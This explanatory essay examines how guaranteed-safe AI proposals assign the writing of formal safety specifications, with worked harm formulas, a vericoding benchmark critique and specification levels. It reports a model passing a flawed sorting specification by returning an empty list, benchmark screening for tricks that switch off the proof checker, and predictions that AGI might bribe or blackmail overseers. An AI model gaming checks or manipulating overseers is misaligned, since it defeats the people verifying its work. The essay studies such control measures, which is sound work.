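# How guaranteed-safe AI proposals treat AI-authored safety specifications

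## What is a safety specification, and why does it matter who writes it?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical proofs to control powerful AI systems. Most developers today rely on testing. Evaluators ask a model a set of questions, or skilled users try to make it misbehave, and the company releases the model if little enough goes wrong. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Under guaranteed-safe proposals, an AI system could act only after a computer had checked a proof that the system stays within stated limits.

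Guaranteed-safe AI proposals take their name and common three-part structure from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its environment. For an AI controller that balances a power grid, it would cover how demand changes through the day, how transmission lines heat up and what happens when a power station goes offline. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

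The specification needs a world model because harm happens in the world. Without one, an engineer can only constrain the relation between what goes into the system and what comes out. That is enough for some properties, such as resistance to maliciously altered inputs, but not for any physical kind of safety, as Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, pointed out. (That document is the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.)

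Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a specification as a function that takes a policy (the rule by which the AI system picks its actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. So somebody has to decide what the number measures and which values are tolerable.

### What a proof covers

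Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. A proof certificate is evidence that accompanies a claim and lets a simple program check it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not a prime number. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, regardless of who found them or how. A proof checker is the small trusted program that checks formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues put its size at a few hundred lines of human-written code. This makes it reasonable to have an untrusted AI system search for proofs, since a faulty proof fails the check.

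The trusted base is everything that has to be right even though the proof does not check it. It includes the checker, the logic behind the checker, the compiler that turned the checker into a running program, the world model, the specification, and the assumption that the deployed system is the one that was analysed. Engineers can reduce the risk of a faulty checker by running several that different people wrote, but this does not protect against a faulty specification, because every checker receives the same one. So as the machinery for finding and checking proofs improves, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", as Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 rewrite of ARIA's thesis.

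People who write machine-checked mathematics already face this problem. The reference manual for Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, describes a procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources, including unaligned AI. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it with one or more checkers, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the trusted statement. According to the manual, the check is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the chance that a formal statement diverges from what its author meant, and leave that risk with the human.

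Wi-Fi security is an example from outside mathematics. In 2017, researchers broke WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks, by tricking devices into reinstalling an encryption key they were already using. WPA2's core components had security proofs, and the attack did not violate the properties proved for its key-exchange step. Those properties left out something users needed, and nobody noticed for more than a decade.

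A valid proof can also miss errors in the world model, though their effect can sometimes be quantified. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification over n steps, then the system should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that minimum is about 37 percent. There is no comparable calculation for a wrong specification, because a system can meet it perfectly, in the model and in reality, and still do something its owners would never have agreed to.

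### Drafting, review and approval

Putting a specification into use takes three separate jobs: drafting it, reviewing whether it matches what was intended, and approving it with the authority to do so. One engineer might do all three for a thermostat. For a system that could injure strangers, the person best able to write the specification is unlikely to be the one entitled to decide how much risk those strangers should bear. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals differ on how much of the drafting they would assign to AI.

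A machine could draft a specification through autoformalisation, which is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Much of the work on it concerns mathematics, where a language model rewrites a theorem from a paper in a form that proof software can process. For a safety specification, the starting text would be a rule in English from, say, a grid operator or a regulator. A translation can be grammatical and provable but still wrong, and a proof checker will not detect the error.

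A short rule, "Do not make things worse than doing nothing," is enough to show this. Here are two ways to formalise it. Both use ω for one complete scenario, meaning one way everything unknown could turn out, and run the world model twice on each scenario, once with the AI controller in charge and once with the controller doing nothing.

Draft A compares averages:

Expected number of people harmed (controller) ≤ Expected number of people harmed (nothing)

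Draft B is the formula that Dalrymple gives as an example, in slightly simplified notation:

Probability over ω of [ ∃v : Harmed(v, controller, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ∃v means "there is some person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. The two runs share the same ω, so each person faces the same weather, equipment failures and luck in both, and the formula applies to anyone who is harmed only when the controller acts.

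In a constructed example, doing nothing harms Ann in 1 percent of scenarios, and in those same scenarios the controller spares Ann but harms Bob. Nobody is harmed in the other 99 percent. Under draft A, the controller passes because the expected number of people harmed is 0.01 with or without it. Under draft B, it fails because the probability that it harms someone who would otherwise have been fine is also 0.01, which is 100 times the limit of 0.0001.

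It would be natural to conclude that draft B is the stricter rule. It isn't, or not always, as two more constructed cases show.

| Constructed case | Draft A | Draft B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 1% of scenarios, doing nothing harms Ann; the controller harms Bob instead | Passes (0.01 against 0.01) | Fails (0.01 against a limit of 0.0001) |
| In 1% of scenarios, doing nothing harms 100 people; the controller spares them and harms Bob | Passes (0.01 against 1) | Fails (0.01 against a limit of 0.0001) |
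| In 1 scenario in 100,000, the controller harms a million people who would have been fine; doing nothing never harms anyone | Fails (10 against 0) | Passes (0.00001 against a limit of 0.0001) |

The result in the last row comes from the words "there is some person". Under Draft B, a scenario counts once, whether it contains one victim or a million.

Both drafts are fair readings of the English. A reviewer can find from the table that draft A allows the controller to swap one victim for another, and that draft B doesn't account for the size of a disaster. Whoever approves the specification must then decide whether a swap is tolerable. If nobody constructs these cases, a proof that the controller meets draft A will still succeed, and the people who asked for the rule may well believe they have draft B.

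*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a similar example from medicine. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Recovery is 80 percent under both, so a rule like draft A cannot distinguish them. But treatment 2 has a 0.1 probability of killing a patient who would have lived without it, and for treatment 1 that probability is zero. The paper observes that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

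They add that outcome statistics alone do not show this difference. No patient is both treated and untreated, so working out who would have lived requires a causal model of how the treatment acts. Draft B therefore requires more of the world model than draft A does, and a drafter who chooses it makes that model harder to build and audit.

### The choices inside the formula

Although Draft B looks complete, a drafter must still fill in several details, and most of these choices do not look like ethical decisions.

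The drafter chooses the set of people that the variable v ranges over. It might be a grid company's customers, everyone in the country, or everyone alive at any time during the run. Adding people can only raise the probability on the left-hand side, so a wider set makes the rule stricter. If the set leaves out maintenance crews, the controller could electrocute them without violating the rule.

In the formula, "Harmed" is a yes-or-no property, which hides severity. If a bruise counts as harm, and doing nothing would have bruised Ann, then a controller that kills her has not harmed anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed. In a later edition of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple uses "Injured" as the example property, which is easier to define but, on an ordinary reading, excludes financial ruin. Richens and colleagues replace the yes-or-no property with a measure of how well off a person ends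 up, and count harm as the expected shortfall against what would have happened otherwise. This distinguishes a bruise from a death, but it requires the drafter to put a number on every outcome for every person.

Philosophers have not settled what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes one who called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to drop it. One of the paper's cases exposes a problem in draft B. A military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to attack, and the rebels would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees, but draft B counts no harm because they all die in the do-nothing run as well. The paper's own definition instead compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, which somebody has to supply. Halpern also co-wrote the framework paper, whose appendix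 adopts a version of this definition as a starting point but calls building it into a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The baseline may be the choice with the largest consequences. For a grid controller, doing nothing could mean a blackout, and almost any controller looks harmless compared with a blackout because most of the people it might hurt would have been hurt anyway. The same controller might fail if it were compared with the human operators it replaces. For this reason, Richens and colleagues make the baseline an explicit input. It is a placebo when the question is whether a drug harms, and standard clinical practice when the question is whether a doctor was negligent. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead, has no time to hand over to its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence, injuring him. He would have been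 injured far worse if the car had done nothing, but he says that if it had alerted him he would have found a way round. Bob is disputing the baseline, and Beckers and colleagues think it a merit of their definition that it brings such disagreements into the open. ARIA's 2026 thesis still uses a do-nothing comparison as its example, though Ammann treats the level of acceptable risk as a choice that the people it affects need to see as legitimate.

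That level is the threshold, 10⁻⁴. There is no mathematical reason to choose it over 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹, and its meaning depends on the period it covers. The formula doesn't state that period, which is the length of each run of the world model. If a run lasts a year, the limit is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm per year. If a run lasts a day and the days are independent, the same formula allows a controller up to about a 3.6 percent chance of harming someone over a year.

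## What do Tegmark and Omohundro keep in human hands?

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) set out a plan that requires people to write the specifications. It appeared a year before the framework paper named this family of proposals. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro founded Beneficial AI Research, an AI safety organisation. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about as well as a human, and they expected some of it to be hostile.

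Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, powerful AI would act only through proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will satisfy certain specifications. The computer scientist George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s to check simpler properties, such as whether a program mixes up types of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to AGI and build chips that won't run any program without a proof. They divide the work into four steps.

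| Step | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge | AI, through machine learning |
| 2. Create the specification that the code must satisfy | People, "assisted by AGI" |
| 3. Generate code that meets the specification | AI |
| 4. Generate a proof that the code meets it | AI |

For a power grid controller, a neural network might first learn to balance supply and demand. People would then state what the controller must never do. An AI system would turn what the network had learned into ordinary software, because a large network is probably too messy to verify directly. It would then search for a proof that the software never does what people ruled out. AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", which is separate from these four steps.

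Tegmark and Omohundro call steps 3 and 4 the two really hard steps and give each a section of the paper, but they state the rule about step 2 in one sentence. Their thirteen challenge problems range from tamper detection to quantum computing, and none is about how to check that a specification matches what its authors meant. The closest is the question of which principles, from Asimov's laws of robotics onwards, anyone could make precise enough to use.

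### What "assisted by AGI" could mean

The assistance is meant to ensure that people specify every desirable property. The paper doesn't describe a method for this, and several quite different ones would fit.

In the most limited role for AI, a person writes the formula and the AI looks for gaps. Draft B, for example, caps the chance of harming anyone who would otherwise have been fine. The AI might ask whether maintenance crews count as people, or construct the case with a million victims. Omohundro has suggested something similar in online forum comments, where he recommends running proposed rules in a "digital twin", a simulation of the physical system, to help people choose between them.

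The AI could have a larger role as a translator, formalising a rule that people state in English. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper counts autoformalisation of specifications among the foundations of provably safe systems, but they never say that it belongs to step 2. Alternatively, the AI could write the entire specification from a one-line request and wait for somebody to accept it.

A company could use any of these arrangements and truthfully report that step 2 was in human hands. Tegmark and Omohundro do set a minimum, though. They concede that people won't understand proofs about very complicated systems, but say people need to understand only the specifications and the verifier. Accepting a formula without reading it would therefore fall short of their plan. The paper leaves open how well people must understand the formula and how anyone could tell whether they do.

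It is also unclear which AGI would help write the specification. Until someone has written one and proved that an AGI meets it, every available AGI is unproved, so the adviser would be one of the systems the specification is supposed to restrain. The checker would reject a bad proof from this adviser, but it wouldn't catch the adviser's failure to mention a property missing from the specification.

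### Why the line falls there

The plan assumes that somebody clever, possibly a superintelligent AI, is looking for a flaw, which security engineers call the security mindset. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the proof checker rather than on establishing whether the AI means well, because the same proof gets the same result whether the AI is hostile or friendly. This reliance is also a good reason to keep AI away from the checker, since an AI that wrote it could make it accept anything.

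They also argue that a missing proof is a danger sign. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way. Even if the step from logic to hardware holds, the argument covers only properties that somebody has stated. If nobody wrote down that the controller must not electrocute maintenance crews, nobody will look for a proof of it or notice that there isn't one. Such a gap is more dangerous with a stronger adversary, which may be why the one sentence on assistance is about completeness.

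The paper predicts that AGI will persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control dangerous facilities, and it proposes hardware that enforces conditions people set in advance. In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro rejects "humans in the loop" because people think too slowly and make good targets. He prefers "Humans-Define-the-Loop", which lets people decide earlier and more calmly. But whoever writes the rule is still a target, and probably a better one than an operator, who can be bribed into only one bad action at a time. Bribing a specification's author buys every action the specification permits, unless another rule, such as a vote, controls how specifications change.

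### How easy are the easy specifications?

Tegmark and Omohundro want to start by getting the safety benefits of properties that are easier to state than "don't harm humans", which they don't claim to know how to write as a formula. Their leading example is computer security, where they write that it is "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

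Here is one way to do it, for every user u and time t:

Access(u, t) → ∃s ≤ t : PresentedValidCredential(u, s)

The formula means that anyone who has access has already presented a valid credential. It is useful, but a computer that never lets anybody in satisfies it. (The paper's example of a compliant lock avoids this problem because it opens *if and only if* someone uses a correct key.) A computer also satisfies the formula when a thief logs in with a stolen password, or when the only password is "00000000". According to the paper, that was the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles for 15 years.

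"Access" is also hard to define. One of the flaws the paper cites is Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 that let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys, without logging in. Heartbleed doesn't violate the formula if access means opening a session, but if access means learning anything from the machine, even serving an ordinary public web page violates it.

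The drafter must also decide what to assume attackers can do. Omohundro says that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He discusses Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells to flip bits in neighbouring ones, which can let attackers extract cryptographic keys. A proof about an idealised digital machine, where cells don't disturb their neighbours, remains valid even when this attack succeeds on a real chip. He proposes building a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic behaviour, working out every dangerous access pattern, and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns.

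That may well be the right fix. But to hold on real hardware against a strong attacker, the easy specification then needs a world model that includes the physics of memory chips. The 2023 paper also calls for this kind of modeling a few pages after describing the login property as easy. It requires precise formal models of the hardware, the adversary's capabilities and the outcomes that count as unacceptable.

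Omohundro has a better case with what he calls coarse guardrails. He lists properties that all software should have, such as no out-of-bounds memory accesses, no type violations and no race conditions (errors that depend on the accidental timing of parallel operations). He proposes a shared "metaspec" that most AI-written programs would have to satisfy. Much of this list is easy to specify, because the rules of the programming language largely determine what counts as a violation, and those rules are the same for a game and a pacemaker.

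Other items on the list need more thought. "No infinite loops", read literally, would rule out every web server, since servers are meant to run until someone stops them. A program should not expose private information, but a banking app has to show customers their balances, so a person must specify whose information may go to whom. He suggests that robots and cars shouldn't crash into things or harm humans, which again requires the drafter to define harm. He grants that rules become subtler as people refine them, but thinks coarse ones are enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes.

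In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro mention DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, only as devices that should not operate without a proof of safety. They don't say that the specification would be easy to write. A rule that refuses any order containing a sequence from a list of known pathogens would be simple, but it would miss a lot because many DNA sequences encode the same protein. If each amino acid can be encoded in three ways, a protein of 100 amino acids has 3¹⁰⁰ possible DNA sequences, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For the AI that designs biological molecules, they set a different standard, "provably safe for humans", which requires a model of what a molecule does inside a body.

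### Who wrote the specifications in the vericoding benchmark?

Tegmark now uses the word "vericoding" for having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. In *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a talk of a few minutes that the research organisation FAR.AI dates to 30 November 2025, he said that the human writes the formal specification, the AI writes the code and the proof, and the human runs a small checker. He did not mention the human getting any assistance. He then quoted success rates of 82, 44 and 27 percent for three programming languages, and described the task as one "where humans just write the spec" and the AI does the rest.

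He was quoting results from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), published that September with Tegmark as a co-author. The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications. More than half are in Lean, and the others are in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, or Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Each task is a file with a specification and blanks for the code and proof. A script screens the model's answer for tricks, such as a command that switches off the proof checker, and inserts the answer into the original file so the model can't weaken the specification. The checker then runs, and if the answer fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

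| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (Rust) | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The rates in the talk are the pooled ones in the middle column. Pooling also exaggerates the gain in another of Tegmark's comparisons. He said that success at verifying existing code, an easier task, had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year, but the 68 percent is for one model and the 96 percent is for all of them together. The best single model reached 89 percent, which is still a large gain. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

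People did not write most of the benchmark's specifications in the form the models received. Bursuc and colleagues took some from existing verification benchmarks and used autoformalisation to produce others from programming exercises and from documentation for mathematical software such as NumPy. Language models then translated specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean to fill out the set. The paper's counts imply that models wrote the Dafny text for 1,667 of the 2,334 tasks behind the 82 percent figure. They formalised 677 of these from programming exercises and translated the other 990 from Lean or Verus, which takes less work than formalising English.

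The team used a language model to compare each translation with its source and look for conditions that had been lost or made trivial. They also inspected a random sample by hand and found a few translations that a trivial program could satisfy. One Dafny specification relied on a function for splitting text into lines but never defined it. The translating model wrote a stand-in that returns the word "dummy" for every input, and replaced the test for valid input with "true".

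The team read five successful solutions for each language and source, at most about 125 in total. Roughly 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had poor translations. So in about a quarter of the sample, a valid proof established something other than what the task's original authors wanted. The sample is small, and its restriction to solved tasks probably raises the share, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy.

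Human drafting is no cure. Bursuc and colleagues trace some of the trivial cases to incomplete specifications that people had written, and their most striking example came from CLEVER, an earlier curated benchmark that supplied it in Lean, so no translation step had damaged it. The program should sort a list and remove duplicates. In slightly simplified notation, the specification requires a sorted result and, for every x:

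x ∈ result ⟺ (x ∈ input ∧ x appears exactly once in result)

A model submitted a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The left side of the formula requires x to be in the returned list, and the right side requires x to appear there exactly once. Both are false for every x when the list is empty, so the two sides agree. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats also satisfies the formula, because it never requires the program to keep an element. "Exactly once" should have been a separate condition. The program fails the worked example in the same file, which gives a list of nine numbers and its correct six-number answer.

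Even so, the benchmark still serves its purpose, which is to measure how well models write code and proofs for whatever specification they get. As Bursuc and colleagues point out, a flawed specification is still a valid task, though not the one they intended. But the way the specifications were produced does undercut the description in the talk. When Tegmark's own collaborators needed thousands of specifications, they had models draft many of them, with fairly light human review in the form of spot-checks.

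### Signal and the 2026 position

A benchmark task can't hurt anyone, so a team might reasonably take more care when specifying a real system. The main test of this is Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Tegmark said in his talk that his team was already verifying it. In April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation, where many of the benchmark's authors work, and the organisation that develops Lean turned the effort into a public challenge called Signal Shot. They announced it at a Paris workshop, which Bhargavan, one of the hosts, described in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026).

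*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), the slide deck from that workshop, written with the foundation, includes a slide headed "The role of AI (today)". On that slide, humans write the specifications, which is emphasised with an exclamation mark, and coding agents can write the proofs. The word "today" seems to describe current practice more than set a permanent rule. The deck also lists tools for autoformalisation and a set of AI agents that "generate, specify, and verify" formal logic.

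Some of Signal's specifications are as easy to review as the 2023 paper said specifications would be. One slide shows a routine from a cryptographic library that does arithmetic on very large numbers, each stored as five 64-bit pieces. The code is built for speed and hard to follow, but its specification has only three conditions: each piece of the output stays within a bound, the whole output stays within a bound, and the output leaves the same remainder as the input when divided by a fixed number p. Anyone who knows the arithmetic can review these conditions. A separate stage of the project covers the protocols by which phones agree on encryption keys. For that stage, somebody has to write down what an attacker can do and which security properties matter, and choices of that kind failed to protect users in WPA2.

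The foundation's software also displays every unproved step and axiom that a proof depends on, with a reason for each, so reviewers can see much of the trusted base. It won't flag a specification like the sorting one, where the proof is complete but the formula is wrong.

In his essay, Omohundro gives machines more of the drafting. He expects formalising the models and safety constraints of physics, engineering, economics and other fields to take enormous effort, and he would have language models do much of it by autoformalising existing manuals and textbooks. He writes that AGI tools for creating the resulting rules "will be essential". He estimates that the formal version of a text is 4 to 10 times as long as the original, so a 300-page safety manual would become 1,200 to 3,000 pages of formal text. Under the 2023 plan, people would still have to understand whatever part of that text serves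 as the specification, along with every definition that part uses.

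## Which machine-written specifications does the 2024 framework paper accept?

In the framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a kind of specification that AI writes and people audit, and they rank it above one kind that people write by hand. The paper allows AI a larger role in drafting than Tegmark and Omohundro, who are among its co-authors, did in their own plan.

The 2024 framework paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not restrict who writes the specification, which could come from a person, an AI or a learning algorithm. The specification should encode the risks society will accept, ideally decided by collective deliberation. Authorship comes up in the paper's scale of eight approaches, numbered 0 to 7.

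| Level | Form of the specification | Who writes it | Who or what interprets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| 1 | No written rule, only opinions on whether the system is safe | Nobody | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | Natural language | Not stated | A black-box AI |
| 3 | Formal, for limited properties | People, by hand | The rules of the formal language |
| 4 | Logic at the top, neural networks for some concepts | Not stated for the logic; training produces the networks | The rules of logic, plus networks nobody can read |
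| 5 | Formal, built from parts | AI, with people auditing every part | The rules of the formal language |
| 6 | Formal, for comprehensive properties | People, by hand | The rules of the formal language |
| 7 | A complete encoding of what people might want in every context | Not stated | Not stated |

### Levels 0 to 4

Level 0 has nothing to check the system against. Level 1 relies on human judges. Their opinions may be good, but a verifier can't prove anything about how they will react to a plan they haven't seen. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. That would be a formal specification, but it would need a world model that predicts those people's judgments.

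At Level 2, the rule is written in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it. "Do not make things worse than doing nothing" doesn't specify whether the controller may harm Bob to spare Ann, so even if a person wrote the whole rule, the AI has to make that important drafting choice each time the question comes up. It might follow draft A for one plan and draft B for the next, and nobody would know.

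Ammann, who helped coordinate the framework paper, has a similar complaint about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. She says in her 31 January 2025 post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that it isn't entirely clear how the list translates into what the model tends to do.

People write Level 3 specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to state. Engineers who design automatic controllers do this routinely, such as by requiring a drone to stay inside a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They recommend specifying the whole system when its components are too hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for recognising pedestrians correctly in camera images, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is mostly about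 positions and speeds.

A limited property can still matter a great deal. Omohundro, commenting under Ammann's post, explained that the DNA synthesis proposal never asked a machine to work out which sequences are safe for people. A biosafety board, say, would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else:

Synthesised(x) → x ∈ PermittedList

This avoids the gaps in a list of known pathogens. The formula is trivial because the board makes all the difficult judgements when it decides which sequences to allow. However, a harmless new sequence stays forbidden until the board approves it.

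At Level 4, the specification's top-level structure is still written in logic, but neural networks can represent concepts that are hard to define. In draft B, "Harmed" could be a network trained on past accidents. A reader could still check the threshold and the comparison with doing nothing, but couldn't tell from the specification what counts as harm.

Suppose the network learned from hospital admissions. Injured people usually go to hospital, so it might do well on the historical record. But a controller that searches through millions of plans could find one that injures people and cuts off the road to the hospital, and the network might score that plan as harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues call the general problem Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks what people care about in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for it. They are also wary of learning a specification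 from data about human preferences, because most sources of such data fit more than one set of preferences, however much data there is, and the learned model is usually unreadable.

### Levels 5 to 7, and what the ranking means

The paper most clearly accepts machine drafting at Level 5, where AI synthesises the parts of the specification and people audit all of them. For draft B, the parts might be the set of people who count, the definition of harm, the baseline and the threshold. Presumably the specification is built from parts so that a person can read one, such as the definition of harm, without holding the whole formula in mind.

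Auditing the parts may not be enough, though. Draft B permits a rare disaster with a million victims even if its definition of harm, baseline and threshold are all fine, because the fault is in how the formula combines them. An auditor would have to check the combination too.

Level 6 is also broad, but people write it by hand, which would take substantial effort according to the paper. For the grid controller, they would have to write down everything that counts as harm, from electrocution to bankruptcy. Level 7 would encode everything people might want, which Ammann says guaranteed-safe AI generally isn't attempting. Guaranteed-safe AI specifies which states a particular system may enter, a more modest task than capturing all human preferences.

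The levels are ordered by how much safety each approach would give "if successfully implemented", regardless of how likely it is to succeed, so AI drafting can outrank human drafting. A perfect Level 3 specification for logins does not cover maintenance crews. A perfect Level 5 specification could cover both, because AI can write far more formal text than a team of people could and, by assumption, the auditors have caught every mistake in it. Level 5's rank therefore depends on a successful audit and is not evidence that audits usually succeed.

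The scale also mixes two questions, how much a specification covers and who wrote it. Separating them shows some gaps:

| | Limited properties | Comprehensive properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People write it by hand | Level 3 | Level 6 |
| AI writes it, people audit every part | No separate level | Level 5, if the parts cover enough |
| AI writes it, people spot-check it | No level | No level |

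Many of the vericoding benchmark's specifications belong in the bottom row. Models wrote them in a formal language, so they aren't Level 2, and people read only a sample of them, so they aren't Level 5. The scale has no level for this method, which is probably the cheapest way to produce formal specifications in bulk.

The reason for ranking comprehensive hand-written specifications (Level 6) above audited AI-drafted ones is less clear. If both succeeded and had the same scope, they would provide the same safety. Perhaps Dalrymple and colleagues expect Level 6 to cover more, or think that someone who writes a formula understands it better than someone who reads it. They don't explain, and they call the whole ordering rough.

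### The expert audit of world models

World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5, and Level 3 is the first to require a human audit. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates the causal models, and people test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already published. A Level 3 world model is a probabilistic causal model, possibly generated with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited. At Level 4, the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

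When language models write the world model as a program, Dalrymple and colleagues place it at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, with higher levels for more thorough human auditing. They also suggest favouring world models that can be translated into English and back with little error, because these would be easier to inspect.

The paper says only "human audited" for specifications and names no experts, perhaps because it is harder to say who they would be. A power engineer can tell whether a transmission line will overheat at a given load. Nobody has comparable expertise in whether a controller should be allowed to harm Bob to spare a hundred other people, although a logician could at least tell that draft A permits it.

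### Three jobs for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues write that AI could help draft specifications by suggesting new ones, criticising proposed ones, and generating cases where two candidates differ. They mention these uses in a single sentence, as a reason to expect AI progress to make specifications easier to write.

Generating cases is the easiest of the three to make precise. Given two drafts, the AI looks for a controller and a world model that together satisfy one draft but not the other. The scenario in which the controller spares Ann and harms Bob is such a case for drafts A and B. A person who has never read a logical formula can say whether that swap is acceptable.

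Suppose that person rejects the swap and also rejects the rare disaster with a million victims. Neither draft fits, so the AI might suggest a third, which counts new victims:

Draft C: Expected number of people v for whom [ Harmed(v, controller, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

The AI can then look for cases that separate draft C from the other two. The last row of this table is new.

| Constructed case | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
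| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In 1% of scenarios, the controller harms Bob instead of Ann | Passes | Fails | Fails (0.01) |
| In 1 scenario in 100,000, the controller harms a million people who would have been fine | Fails | Passes | Fails (10) |
| In 1 scenario in 20,000, the controller harms one person; doing nothing never harms anyone | Fails | Passes | Passes (0.00005) |

Drafts A and C are each stricter than the other in some cases. Draft A forbids any increase in expected victims, while draft C allows a small one. Someone has to decide whether a one-in-20,000 chance of hurting one person is small enough to allow.

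Draft C is stricter than draft B, so any controller that passes C also passes B. This is because whenever there are new victims, there is at least one, so the expected number of new victims can never be smaller than the probability that there are any. An AI could prove this and a proof checker could confirm it, so the reviewer wouldn't have to look for a controller that passes C but fails B.

Comparing drafts won't reveal a flaw they share. If all three leave maintenance crews out of the set of people who count, a crew member's death won't affect the result under any of them. Criticism is better suited to finding this kind of flaw. Ammann suggests having an AI look for consequences of a specification that it predicts will surprise the reviewer. For example, it could present a plan that passes draft C but electrocutes a repair worker. This needs only one draft, but it depends on the AI correctly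 predicting what people would object to.

### Inferring what old software was meant to do

The paper's Example 4.6, which concerns old software full of exploitable bugs, gives AI a larger role. An AI "Software Engineer" infers from the existing code what the program was meant to do, refines the specification in conversation with stakeholders, and writes a new version free of bugs. The specification is the intended function plus the absence of bugs and vulnerabilities.

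Code records what a program does, but the intention behind it may be lost. For example, a water company's billing program might charge nothing whenever a meter reading is lower than the previous one. Somebody may have added this on purpose, because a lower reading means the company has replaced the meter. Or it may be a bug, because old meters roll over from 99,999 to zero. If the agent treats the behaviour as intended, it can prove that the new program gives customers a free bill at every rollover. If it treats every drop as a rollover, customers with new meters will get enormous bills.

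Somebody at the water company may know the answer, so the conversation with stakeholders is essential. But the agent chooses what to ask, and it can't ask about the zero charge unless it notices that the charge is odd. Ammann would also have AI infer specifications from a program's tests, which would help if a past programmer wrote a test for a replaced meter.

In the paper's code translation example, an AI rewrites a program in a new language, and the main requirement is that the new version does what the old one did. No one has to infer what the program was meant to do, but any mistakes in the original, such as errors in its billing logic, carry over to the new version.

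In Example 4.6, Dalrymple and colleagues list the inferred function as the specification and the act of inferring it as the world model. Both come from a single reading of the code by the agent that also writes the new program. If that agent misread the code, the specification, program and proof can all be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues don't say whether the stakeholders read the formal text or only answer questions in English. This is Level 5 if they audit every part of the text, but an unaudited AI-written specification if they only answer questions.

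### Can a specification be both sufficient and achievable?

In online discussion of the paper, one critic wrote that no version of the safety specification looked both sufficient and achievable. For instance, some researchers hope to formalise respect for boundaries, which the critic thought achievable but not sufficient, because it doesn't distinguish good influences on a person's mind from bad ones. On this view, a sufficient specification would need a rule that lets an AI change someone's ideas radically but not drive them insane.

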